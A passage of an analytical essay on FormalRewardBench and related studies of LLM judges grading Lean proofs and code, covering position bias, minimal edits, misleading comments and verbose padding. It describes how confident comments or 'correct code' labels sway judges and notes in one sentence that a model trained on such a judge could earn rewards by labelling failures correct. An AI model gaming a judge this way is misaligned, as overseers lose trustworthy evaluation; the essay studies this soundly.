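Accuracy is A + F with the correct proof first and A + S with it second. Agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same proof both times, is A + W. All four shares can be calculated from published figures using these sums. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has an A of 59.8%, and its accuracy is 85.0% with the correct proof first and 69.7% with it second. F is therefore 25.2%, S is 9.9%, and W is the remaining 5.1%. A + W is 64.9%, which matches the agreement that Ulusan and colleagues report.

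The three judges from the start of this section all have an A of 25%, but the other shares differ (assuming that the wrong proof always looks better):

| Judge | A | F | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Finds a quarter of the errors, otherwise picks the first proof | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Finds a quarter of the errors, otherwise picks the better-looking proof | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

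A − W, the pairwise counterpart of $J$, is how often the judge picks the first proof when that proof is correct, minus how often it does so when that proof is wrong. It is zero for the coin-flipper, a judge that always picks the first proof, and the judge that counts e's. F − S measures position bias in the same way.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, interpret verdicts that change with the order as a sign of random guessing. That fits when F and S are about equal, but a large gap between them points to position bias. Some changes may have nothing to do with order. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. Ulusan and colleagues also sampled their judges' outputs with some randomness, so repeating each order several times would help separate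 noise from position bias.

A large W can mean that the judge consistently prefers something the wrong proofs share, or that its answers were unusable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained on mathematics, has 98.4% agreement and 0% accuracy, so W is 98.4%. Ulusan and colleagues take this to mean that it consistently selects the wrong proof, which would require it to recognise nearly every wrong proof across five error types that look very different. More likely, it often failed to name a proof in the expected format, and the scoring program counted this as the same wrong answer in both orders. The paper doesn't explain how such answers were scored. *VerifierBench* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by treating a missing or malformed verdict as a separate outcome that earns no credit.

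### Pairs that look alike and pairs that don't

The four shares describe how a judge fails, but the design of the pairs can also reveal why. Imagine a benchmark with two kinds of pair. In matched pairs, both proofs look equally good. In opposed pairs, the wrong proof looks better. The position-consistent accuracy of four simple judges would be:

| Judge | Matched pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
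| Guesses | 25% | 25% |
| Follows appearance only | 25% | 0% |
| Finds half the errors, otherwise guesses | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Finds half the errors, otherwise follows appearance | 62.5% | 50% |

The surface judge can't tell the proofs in matched pairs apart, so it guesses and gets 25%. In opposed pairs, it picks the wrong proof every time. The judge in the last row gets 50% from the errors it finds. In matched pairs, it guesses on the other half and gains another 12.5 points, but in opposed pairs it chooses that half by appearance, picks the wrong proof and gains nothing.

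The drop from matched to opposed pairs therefore indicates surface preference, and the overall level indicates verification, but only if the errors in both kinds of pair are equally hard to find. Suppose a judge ignores appearance and guesses whenever it finds no error. If it finds half the errors in matched pairs but only a third in opposed pairs, it scores 62.5% and 50%, the same as the judge in the last row. The four shares still distinguish the two judges. On opposed pairs, the judge that follows appearance has a W of 50%, while the other judge's failures are split evenly among F, S and W, at about 17% each.

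The drop is also easy to miss. It can't exceed 25 points even for a pure surface judge, and it shrinks as verification improves. With 50 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between 62.5% and 50% is about 10 points, so a 12.5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Adding pairs in which the correct proof looks better makes the contrast much larger, because a pure surface judge would score 100% on those and 0% on opposed pairs. One way to make such pairs is to pad the correct proofs as well as the wrong ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this design to test reward models on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each right and wrong answer appears in three styles, from concise to detailed with formatting, and every combination is compared. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest reward models at the time,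 scored only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Psychologists have long used the same logic to separate deliberate from automatic responses. *Attention, memory and consciousness* traces it to Larry Jacoby's memory experiments of 1991, which compared conditions where two mental processes favour the same answer with conditions where they favour opposite ones. Adapted to proofs from the formulas in *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, the estimates are:

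$$\text{verification} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{correct proof looks better}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{wrong proof looks better})$$

$$\text{surface preference} = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{wrong proof looks better})}{1 - \text{verification}}$$

A judge that finds half the errors and otherwise picks the better-looking proof is right on all the pairs where the correct proof looks better and on half the pairs where the incorrect proof looks better. Its verification score is therefore 0.5 and its surface preference score is 1. A judge that guesses, scored on single verdicts, gets 0 for verification and 0.5 for surface preference.

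These formulas assume the two processes are independent, which may not be true for LLM judges. A confident comment might lead a judge to skip a step it would otherwise have checked. The judge would then find fewer errors because of the proof's appearance, so a fixed verification rate would not describe its behavior.

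## Minimal single-point edits

Claude Opus 4.5 made each of these pairs by changing one small thing in a correct DeepSeek-Prover proof. The two proofs therefore have almost the same length, layout and style, which makes these pairs the closest in FormalRewardBench to the matched pairs described above.

### Two ways to break a proof

Ulusan and colleagues used two prompts. Under the first, Claude had to make exactly one change, ideally of one to three characters, and leave everything else alone. The prompt lists five kinds of change:

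| What changes | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The name of a cited fact | `add_comm` to `mul_comm` |
| A variable or assumption | `n` to `m`, `h1` to `h2` |
| A tactic | `ring` to `omega`, `simp` to `rfl` |
| An operator | `+` to `*`, `<=` to `<` |
| The assumptions passed to a tactic | one added or removed |

The second prompt is only about using the wrong hypothesis (Lean users' term for an assumption). Claude had to replace the hypothesis a proof needed with another that was available at the same point and similar enough to be confused with it. The suggested edits include swapping hypotheses `h1` and `h2`, citing the wrong inequality in a chain of calculations, and applying the wrong induction hypothesis.

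A short program could make many of these edits. Ulusan and colleagues preferred a language model, arguing that telling a meaningful change from one that merely breaks the syntax takes reasoning and an understanding of code.

### An error of two characters

This is the correct half of the paper's own example, with the theorem renamed and the variables declared:

```
theorem lt_chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
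  lt_trans h1 h2
```

This proof has no `by` because it uses no tactics and gives Lean the finished object directly. `lt_trans` is the fact that if `x < y` and `y < z`, then `x < z`. In Lean it works like a function that takes a proof of `x < y` and then a proof of `y < z`, and returns a proof of `x < z`.

The theorem's goal is `a < c`, so `x` must be `a` and `z` must be `c`. The first argument must then prove `a < y` for some `y`. `h1` proves `a < b`, so `y` is `b`. The second argument must therefore prove `b < c`, which `h2` does.

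The incorrect proof is `lt_trans h2 h1`. The goal is the same, so the first argument still has to prove `a < y`. But `h2` proves `b < c`, so Lean reports a type mismatch. The proof would also fail if we started from the arguments instead of the goal. `h2` would make `x` equal to `b` and `y` equal to `c`, so the second argument would have to prove that `c` is less than something, but `h1` proves `a < b`.

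To catch this, a judge needs to know what `h1` and `h2` state and the order of `lt_trans`'s arguments. A rough paraphrase like "combine the two inequalities by transitivity" isn't enough, because it describes both versions. A mathematician would accept either version on paper, so a judge could understand the mathematics and still grade the proof incorrectly, as with the superfluous `rfl` earlier.

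In this example both hypotheses are on the line above. In a longer proof, `h1` may come from a step thirty lines earlier, and a tactic such as `rw [h3] at h1` may have changed it since. The judge then has to track the proof state to know what `h1` means when the proof uses it.

### Edits that break nothing

Here is another correct proof of the same theorem:

```
theorem lt_chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c := by
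  linarith [h1, h2]
```

Swapping `h1` and `h2` leaves the proof correct here, because `linarith` ignores the order of the facts in its brackets. Deleting `h2` from the brackets also leaves it correct, because `linarith` already uses every suitable hypothesis in the proof state and the brackets are only for extra facts. Changing `ring` to `omega` can be harmless too, since both tactics can prove `x + y = y + x`. All three edits follow the prompt's suggestions, and none produces an incorrect proof.

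Software testers have long had this problem in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a program, such as turning `x==y` into `x!=y`, to check whether its tests detect them. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) explains that testers exclude these equivalent mutants when they calculate the share of mutants killed. In a preference pair, the judge corresponds to the tests, and an edited proof that still proves the theorem corresponds to an equivalent mutant.

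The best figures on how often edits are harmless come from the neighbouring field of program verification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutated programs in Dafny, a language in which a verifier checks each program against a formal specification. Of 118,458 mutants, 25.7% still passed. The rate depended heavily on the edit. Replacing one arithmetic operator with another left 13% of mutants passing, while swapping two neighbouring statements left 60%. The rate also depends on how tightly the specification constrains the program. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), where language models fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, only about 1% of 25,457 single-point mutants still passed.

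Amaral and colleagues then had to work out why mutants survived, because survival can also mean that the specification is too weak. One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors, of which 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 pointed to gaps in the specifications, and 50 remained unclear. Sorting edited proofs for preference pairs is much easier in Lean. If an edited proof still compiles as a proof of the same theorem, it is correct, and the benchmark designer can discard it without working out why.

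Powerful tactics make harmless edits more likely because they can prove a goal without being given each step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes an extreme case from a test of models that translate ordinary proofs into Lean. The experimenters changed a 49 to a 48 in one proof, and a model translated the whole argument as `by norm_num`, which calls a tactic for numerical calculations. The planted error was lost because neither number appears in the Lean proof.

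The designer has to recompile every edited proof, however obviously wrong it looks, because the edit may be harmless. If a quarter of the edits were harmless and nobody removed them, a perfect judge scoring proofs separately would give both proofs in those pairs the same score. Ties count as failures, so the judge's accuracy could be at most 75%.

The edit also has to leave the theorem statement unchanged, because changing `<=` to `<` there would produce a different theorem. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that deliberately alters a statement and reruns the old proof to see whether each assumption matters. In one example, it drops the assumption `m ≤ n` from the theorem that `n - m + m = n` for natural numbers. The old proof then fails, and random testing finds a counterexample: with `n = 0` and `m = 1`, the left side is 1 instead of 0 because Lean's natural-number subtraction stops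 at zero.

### APRIL

In February 2026, three months before FormalRewardBench, a group at the University of Washington released a much larger collection of broken Lean proofs. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, wanted to train models to fix failed proofs, but public collections contain almost nothing except correct ones. They therefore started from 39,492 correct proofs and broke them in four ways:

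- For theorem mutations, they replaced one cited fact with a related one from a search engine for Lean libraries.
- For tactic mutations, they swapped one to three tactics for others with a similar job, such as `linarith` for `nlinarith`.
- For line mutations, they blanked out one line and had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, fill it in.
- For multi-line mutations, they blanked out everything after a random line, up to half the proof, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a new ending.

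Wang and colleagues discarded the altered proofs that still compiled and kept the 260,125 that failed, between six and seven per theorem. Theorem mutations make up 59.5% of these failures. The resulting dataset, APRIL, pairs each broken proof with the correct one, Lean's error message, the proof state at the error, and an explanation by DeepSeek-V3.

Training on APRIL helped a great deal. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, went from repairing 1.1% of broken proofs in a single attempt to 27.4%, slightly more than the 26.8% of Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, a prover eight times its size. The smaller Gödel-Prover-V2-8B more than doubled its score, but the gain was very uneven:

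| Type of mutation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Line | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Multi-line | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| All | 15.5% | 34.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the two types that follow fixed rules, though Qwen3-4B, which started from almost nothing, improved on all four. One possible reason is that theorem mutations dominate the training data. Another is that a rule produces a recognisable kind of error, which a model can learn to reverse by swapping one name back. Anyone who trains a judge on edited proofs should therefore test it on errors made in some other way.

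These repair scores are not detection scores, because the models knew that the proof was broken and received Lean's error message.

### Rules or a language model?

APRIL weakens the argument for having a language model choose the edits. It generates edits with rules, which can't select only meaningful changes, but Lean separates those from the rest afterwards. APRIL has no rule for swapping hypotheses, though a program could easily do that too.

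Wang and colleagues also tried a method close to FormalRewardBench's, but it failed. When they asked a language model to put an "interesting" error into a correct proof, it kept making the same few superficial changes, even when they increased the randomness of its output. They then gave it a list of well-known Lean pitfalls to choose from, but it often ignored the pitfall, rewrote five to ten lines, or altered the theorem itself, and many of the new proofs still compiled.

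Claude Opus 4.5 may well be better at this, and its instructions were stricter. But none of the three filters that Ulusan and colleagues describe measures how much Claude changed or how varied its changes were. If most of the 50 edits swapped two hypotheses, this part of the benchmark would mainly test one skill. Comparing the texts of the 50 pairs would show both the size and the variety of the changes, and would take an afternoon.

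A language model can make the edits more realistic. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) cites earlier findings that mutants are more useful when they resemble real bugs. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), one system's model-written mutants resembled real bugs much more closely than rule-based ones did, but fewer of them compiled and more were duplicates. Deliberately incorrect Lean proofs are supposed to fail to compile, so duplicates are the greater concern here.

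APRIL's line mutations offer a third option. DeepSeek-V3 was trying to fill in the missing line correctly, so its errors are real mistakes rather than imitations. The rest of the proof stays the same, as in a minimal edit. But a whole line can differ in style as well as correctness, so a judge's surface preferences could affect its verdict.

### How the judges did

These are the position-consistent accuracies on the 50 minimal edits for six of the judges:

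| Judge | Kind of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general-purpose | 46% |
| Selene-1-70B | trained as a judge | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general-purpose | 42% |
| CompassJudger-14B | trained as a judge | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | general-purpose | 26% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | prover | 8% |
| Coin flips | | 25% |

With only 50 pairs, small differences in score mean little. Random guessing would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 42% or higher, so the top three judges are doing better than chance. GPT-5.2 and CompassJudger-14B are not clearly better than chance.

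Claude Opus 4.5 does seem to recognise some of the errors. Across the whole benchmark, it picked the wrong proof in both orders on only about a dozen pairs. Even if all of those were minimal edits, it would still have been consistently right on 23 of the 50 and consistently wrong on about 12. How many errors it found depends on what it does when it misses one. If it finds a share $q$ of the errors and flips a coin each time otherwise, its accuracy is

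$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{4},$$

and 46% means that it found 28% of them. If it picks the first proof whenever it finds no error, it found the full 46%. Either way, it missed more than half, in proofs that another Claude prompt had broken.

Selene's 44% is weak evidence of verification. It was wrong in both orders on 34% of all pairs, or 85. At most two of those can be Python pairs, because it got 96% of that type right, so it was wrong in both orders on at least 83 of the 200 Lean pairs, or more than 40%. Ulusan and colleagues don't break down the 34% by error type, but if the minimal edits are typical of the Lean pairs, Selene was consistently wrong on them about as often as it was consistently right, as a judge with a firm preference unrelated to correctness would be.

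Gödel-Prover's score of 8% is too low to come from random guessing. Position bias could explain that score, but not why the prover was wrong in both orders on 52.8% of pairs across the whole benchmark. There is no obvious reason for it to choose the broken version of two nearly identical proofs, so many of its answers may have been unusable.

### Spotting the odd token

Minimal edits isolate verification better than the other four types because the rest of the proof stays fixed. In the other types, the wrong proof is written separately and can differ from the correct one in length, author and approach. A judge's bias on these features can outweigh correctness (CompassJudger-14B scores 2% on the verbose proofs).

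Because the two proofs are nearly identical, a judge given both can locate the error by comparing them word by word. Locating the error is often the hardest part of checking a proof, and the judge then only has to pick the version that looks more normal. For example, it can correctly choose `lt_trans h1 h2` over `lt_trans h2 h1` because the hypotheses are in numerical order, without checking what either one states.

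With pointwise scoring, the judge sees one proof at a time, so it can't compare the two versions. On minimal edits, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% and GPT-5.2 scored 40%. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, scored highest, at 54%. A judge that picks scores at random on a fine scale gets nearly 50%, so these results don't show that any of the three can find the errors. A familiar-looking order can also raise the score of a single proof, so pointwise scoring doesn't remove that clue.

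Renaming the hypotheses would. Here the names in the statement have changed places:

```
theorem lt_chain (a b c : Nat) (h2 : a < b) (h1 : b < c) : a < c :=
  lt_trans h2 h1
```

This proof is correct, and `lt_trans h1 h2` now fails. A judge that checks the types will switch its answer, but one that relies on the usual order of the hypotheses will pick the broken proof. Lean can confirm the correct answers for both versions, so a benchmark designer could add a renamed version of every hypothesis swap and give credit only to judges that get both right.

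## Natural-language justification of wrong proofs

The wrong proofs in this part of FormalRewardBench began as failed proof attempts by provers, to which Claude Opus 4.5 added comments. The prompt that Ulusan and colleagues used includes the instruction "Do not focus on correctness, only on explaining the approach and logic" and does not reveal that the proof failed. Claude could therefore explain each step as though it worked without having to lie.

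The comments, which run from `--` to the end of a line, exploit judges' bias toward detailed explanations, but Lean ignores them. Claude might have fixed the code while adding the comments, but the rejection filter would then have removed the result. The filter would not have caught a change that left the proof broken in a different way. A designer could detect such changes by deleting the comments and comparing the remaining code with the original attempt, but the paper doesn't mention this check.

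### A good argument above a bad proof

This is the paper's own example, with the theorem and its variable renamed:

```
theorem times_zero (k : Nat) : k * 0 = 0 := by
  -- First rewrite using commutativity
  rw [Nat.mul_comm]
  -- Now k * 0 becomes 0 * k, apply zero_mul
  rw [Nat.mul_zero]
```

`Nat.mul_comm` is the fact that `a * b = b * a`. The only product in the goal is `k * 0`, so the first rewrite swaps its factors and the goal becomes `0 * k = 0`. The second rewrite uses `Nat.mul_zero`, the fact that `n * 0 = 0`, so `rw` looks for a product with a zero on the right. Because the zero is now on the left, `rw` finds nothing to rewrite and Lean reports an error.

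`Nat.zero_mul`, the fact that `0 * n = 0`, would have worked in the last line. Deleting the first rewrite would also have worked, because `Nat.mul_zero` applies directly to the original goal.

The reasoning in these comments is valid, although Ulusan and colleagues describe the comments as justifying flawed reasoning. The comments describe swapping the factors and then using the fact that zero times anything is zero, which is a correct proof. The second comment names the right fact, but the line below it cites a different one. A judge that reads the comments and skims the code will probably accept this proof. But the comments help a judge that compares each one with the line below it, because the mismatch shows where the error is.

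Comments can help models diagnose flaws much more accurately. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) describes a test in which language models looked for planted security flaws in the same executable blockchain code, with and without its original comments. Correct diagnoses rose from 24% without the comments to 60% with them, and most of the gain came where the comments revealed the missing check.

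### The scores

The table compares the 50 commented proofs with the 50 minimal edits. The pairwise figures are position-consistent accuracies, where random guessing would give 25%.

| Judge | Pairwise, commented | Pairwise, minimal edits | Pointwise, commented | Pointwise, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 26% | 34% | 40% |
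| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 42% | 72% | 42% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 10% | 22% | 34% | 52% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | not reported | not reported | 20% | 54% |

Ulusan and colleagues give pairwise scores by error type for 23 judges. The scores average 23% on wrong proofs with confident comments and 22% on minimal edits, which add no comments. Eleven judges did better on the commented proofs, seven did worse, and five did equally well on both. The comparison is loose, since the errors come from different sources and may differ in difficulty, but it does not suggest that confident comments generally make judges much easier to fool.

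Con-J-Qwen2-7B is the most striking exception. With pointwise scoring, it passed only 20% of the commented pairs, against 54% of the minimal edits and 62% of the verbose proofs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that misleading explanations are its weak point. They may be right, and the drop is too big to be chance. But the same judge passed only 32% of the forced mistakes, which had no deliberately added explanations, so it can do badly for other reasons. Pointwise scoring also counts ties as failures. When language models scored pairs of programs from 1 to 5 in *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), about half of the pairs tied. Con-J may have scored the commented proofs higher or given most pairs equal scores.

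Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the opposite problem. Its pointwise score of 72% is the highest of any judge on these pairs (the paper's text names Opus as the highest, but its table has Sonnet ahead), and a judge that scored at random would almost never do so well. On the same pairs shown side by side, it scored 32%, which is not clearly better than coin flips. Perhaps the comments swayed it only when it could compare a commented proof with the other one. That would fit Tripathi and colleagues' finding that side-by-side comparison magnifies irrelevant differences. Position bias would also lower the pairwise score, but the paper doesn't break it down by error type.

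Even the 72% doesn't show that the proofs were checked. If the correct proofs had fewer comments, a judge that penalized comments would score well on these pairs without checking any steps.

### From low scores to "comments fool judges"

Suppose a judge does badly on these pairs. To conclude that the comments fooled it, one has to accept four premises:

1. When the judge fails a pair, it prefers the commented proof. This is often false. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 24 of these 50 pairs, but across the whole benchmark it picked the wrong proof in both orders only about 13 times. In roughly half of the 24 failures, at least, it changed its answer with the order.
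2. The judge would have passed the pair if the comments had been absent. Nobody knows, because the benchmark doesn't include the same wrong proofs without comments. These are real mistakes by strong provers, and they may be hard to spot with or without an explanation.
3. The comments worked because they argued for the proof. They also made it longer and gave it a different style, so the judge may have responded to one of those changes.
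4. The comments made the judge worse at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. They may instead have made it readier to accept any proof, including correct ones. Only correct proofs with comments could show the difference, and the benchmark has no such set.

The second and fourth premises need a control that would be easy to add. The annotation prompt doesn't depend on the proof being wrong, so Claude could add comments to the correct proofs in the same way. A short script could strip the comments from every proof, and rerunning Lean could confirm that it accepts and rejects the same proofs as before. Each theorem would then give four pairs: comments on neither proof, on both, on the wrong one only, and on the correct one only. With 50 theorems and each pair shown in both orders, each judge would give 400 verdicts instead of 100.

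If a judge does worse when only the wrong proof has comments than when neither proof does, the comments caused the drop. If it also does better when only the correct proof has comments, it favours commented proofs in general. Pairs in which both proofs have comments show whether the judge can still find errors when neither proof has that advantage. FormalRewardBench includes only pairs with comments added to the wrong proof, and the paper doesn't say whether the correct proofs have comments of their own.

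### The same program before and after

This kind of comparison exists for ordinary program code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected human-written solutions to beginner programming-contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems, with one correct and one wrong solution to each, and removed all existing comments. Six LLM judges then had to reason about each program and call it correct or incorrect, before and after one of six changes that left its behaviour alone:

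- a comment consisting of the words "correct code"
- a comment attributing the program to an expert
- a comment attributing it to a beginner
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random 24-letter variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

The bare words "correct code" had a large effect. These are the results for Python, where the last column is Youden's $J$ in percentage points:

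| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 47.8 → 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 43.2 → 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 44.9 → 48.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 32.5 → 41.4 |

With the comment, every judge accepted many more wrong programs but also more correct ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates fell slightly for GPT-4o and Gemini and rose for the other two judges, as it did for the two smaller judges that the table omits. The comment mainly made the judges more lenient and did not consistently make them worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

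The figures for LLaMA show how misleading a one-sided design can be. The difference is 32.5 points when neither program has the comment and 41.4 when both do. If only the wrong programs had the comment, as in FormalRewardBench, the comparison would be between 49.0% and 41.9%, a difference of 7.1 points, and LLaMA would appear almost unable to recognise a wrong program. That small difference is a poor measure of whether LLaMA can find errors, but it would still matter to anyone training a model on LLaMA's verdicts, because the model could earn rewards by labelling its failures "correct code".

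Comments that misdescribed the task did more damage. With them, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of the correct Java programs instead of 86.5%, and its $J$ fell from 49.8 to 38.3 points. Moon and colleagues show one case in which the judge used the false description in its reasoning to reject a correct program. Across all judges and languages, the average absolute change in accuracy was 15.3 points when comments misdescribed the task and 5.6 points when they named a beginner as the author. Claims of expertise had little effect on most judges.

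None of the six changes closely matches the Lean probe, because none adds a plausible explanation of the program's own faulty steps. A study of visual questions is closer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without a justification that a language model had written for that answer. With justifications, the judges' average rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and their average rate of rejecting correct answers fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. As with "correct code", the judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, while their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change.

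Cai and colleagues also included controls for the content of the explanation, which the third premise depends on. Generic text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made judges slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. So, at least on visual questions, extra text alone doesn't persuade judges, and the explanation has to support the answer being judged.

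### Newer judges and possible defences

The judges that Moon and colleagues tested are now old, and current models are far better at finding bugs. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. The programs differed from Moon and colleagues', and Farrag didn't vary the comments, but comments have much less room to do harm when a judge catches 99% of bugs.

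No one seems to have repeated Moon and colleagues' experiment with models this recent. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a related one on two small Qwen models and a GPT-based judge. They kept two candidate programs fixed and added cues to the judge's prompt, such as appeals to authority. Accuracy tended to rise when a cue favoured the right candidate and fall, sometimes drastically, when it favoured the wrong one. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when justifications came with them, although Luna was susceptible on a second set of questions. Ability alone doesn't explain this, because Luna itself answered fewer of the questions correctly than the average judge.

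As a defence, Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases and work through the program on them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, this cut the harm from "correct code" on wrong programs from 11.7 points to 6.7 and removed most of the effect of misdescribed tasks. It also lowered accuracy on programs without comments from about 72% to 67%. The judge did not actually run the tests, so it could get their results wrong too.

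Telling a model to ignore false comments can restore only part of the accuracy it loses to them. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of Python programs containing such comments. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, the comments lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7% on one set of problems, and an instruction to ignore them raised it only to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction recovered about half of the loss.

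Deleting the comments before the judge sees the code is simpler. Jiang and colleagues did this to both programs in each pair, and average accuracy across 12 judges fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%, so ordinary comments evidently help a little. Deleting comments can't change whether a Lean proof is correct, and anyone who uses a judge to train a prover could do it automatically. Some English would remain, because a prover names its own intermediate facts and could call one `obviously_true`, but a script could rename those too.

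### From programs to proofs

The evidence from code makes it likely that comments affect LLM judges of Lean proofs, partly by making them more lenient towards both correct and incorrect proofs. However, this evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Lean should be safer in one respect. The programming problems were in English, so a comment that misdescribed the task could confuse a judge about what the program was for. A Lean theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish, a few lines above the proof, so a comment that contradicted it would be easy to catch.

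Ji and colleagues point out that whether a Lean step is correct depends on the proof state, and that a step can be mathematically true but useless for the current goal. The proof state doesn't appear in the text of the proof, so a judge has to work it out tactic by tactic. Comments such as "Now k * 0 becomes 0 * k" describe how the state changes, so the judge can accept the description instead of working out the change itself. A judge that has lost track of a long proof has a strong reason to rely on these comments, and it can't test a step on an example input as it could a Python function.

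People can have similar trouble with formal statements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether formal conditions on a program's output were correct, with various kinds of comment or none. Comments didn't generally improve their accuracy, but incomplete comments made them more confident than no comments did.

Lean can print the true proof state after every tactic, so a test designer could directly test whether judges rely on comments to follow that state. The designer would insert accurate comments throughout a proof and then falsify one. In the example above, the comment before the last line could read "the goal is still k * 0 = 0". The last line would work if that were true, so a judge that relies on the comment would accept a proof that a judge tracking the proof state would reject.

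## Verbose padding

For these pairs, Ulusan and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write long proofs with intermediate lemmas (facts proved on the way to the goal), case splits and advanced tactics. They kept attempts that Lean rejected. They wanted to hide a flaw in a large amount of sophisticated-looking material.

According to the paper's main text, the researchers prompted for such proofs "while ensuring the final proof is incorrect". But the published prompt doesn't ask for an error, so only the rejection filter ensured that the proofs were incorrect.

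### Claude's own mistakes

Claude wasn't trying to fail, so most of the errors are unintentional. That makes them realistic, but the scores are harder to interpret than if Ulusan and colleagues had padded proofs that contained a known error.

A theorem could enter this part of the benchmark only if at least one of Claude's three long attempts failed, which favours harder theorems. Minimal edits have no such requirement, because Claude could break a correct proof of even the easiest theorem. If a judge does worse on verbose proofs than on minimal edits, the difference may be partly due to harder theorems.

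The number of errors in each proof is also unknown. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had language models prove 300 theorems in a very simple logical language and checked every step with a program. They found logical errors in 91 of Claude Opus 4.5's proofs and estimate that it made 1,659 such errors, or about 18 per faulty proof. GPT-5.2 made between two and three per faulty proof. Lean is a different language, but a long failed proof by Claude could easily contain several errors, and a judge needs to find only one of them.

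### The scores

These are the results on the 50 verbose pairs, with the minimal edits for comparison. The pairwise columns give position-consistent accuracy, where coin flips would score 25%.

| Judge | Pairwise, verbose | Pairwise, minimal edits | Pointwise, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 26% | 46% |
| LMUnit-72B | 22% | 32% | 14% |
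| Selene-1-70B | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 2% | 28% | 12% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 0% | 16% | 2% |

The three general-purpose models at the top did at least as well on the verbose proofs as on the minimal edits, while the four models trained as judges did worse. Both Claude models are clearly above chance. GPT-5.2 is borderline, since coin flips would reach 36% about one time in twenty.

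Of the seven judge models with published scores on these pairs, three scored 0–2%: RISE-Judge and the two versions of CompassJudger. The other four scored between 6% and 22%, and the best of them, LMUnit and Selene, did about as well as coin flips would. Ulusan and colleagues write that judge models collapse to 0–2%, which is true only of the first three.

Claude Opus 4.5's 60% is the highest pairwise score of any model on these pairs, even though Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the wrong proofs. It was consistently right on 30 pairs and consistently wrong on at most about 13, its total for the whole benchmark. It may have found many of the errors. It may also have preferred shorter proofs, since a judge that always picks the shorter proof would score close to 100% if the wrong proofs are nearly always longer. (The paper doesn't give the lengths. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained to break theorems into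 subgoals, so some of its correct proofs may be long too.)

Con-J-Qwen2-7B had the highest pointwise score, 62%. A preference for brevity could also explain this, although the score is not clearly better than random scoring on a fine scale.

### Liking length or losing track

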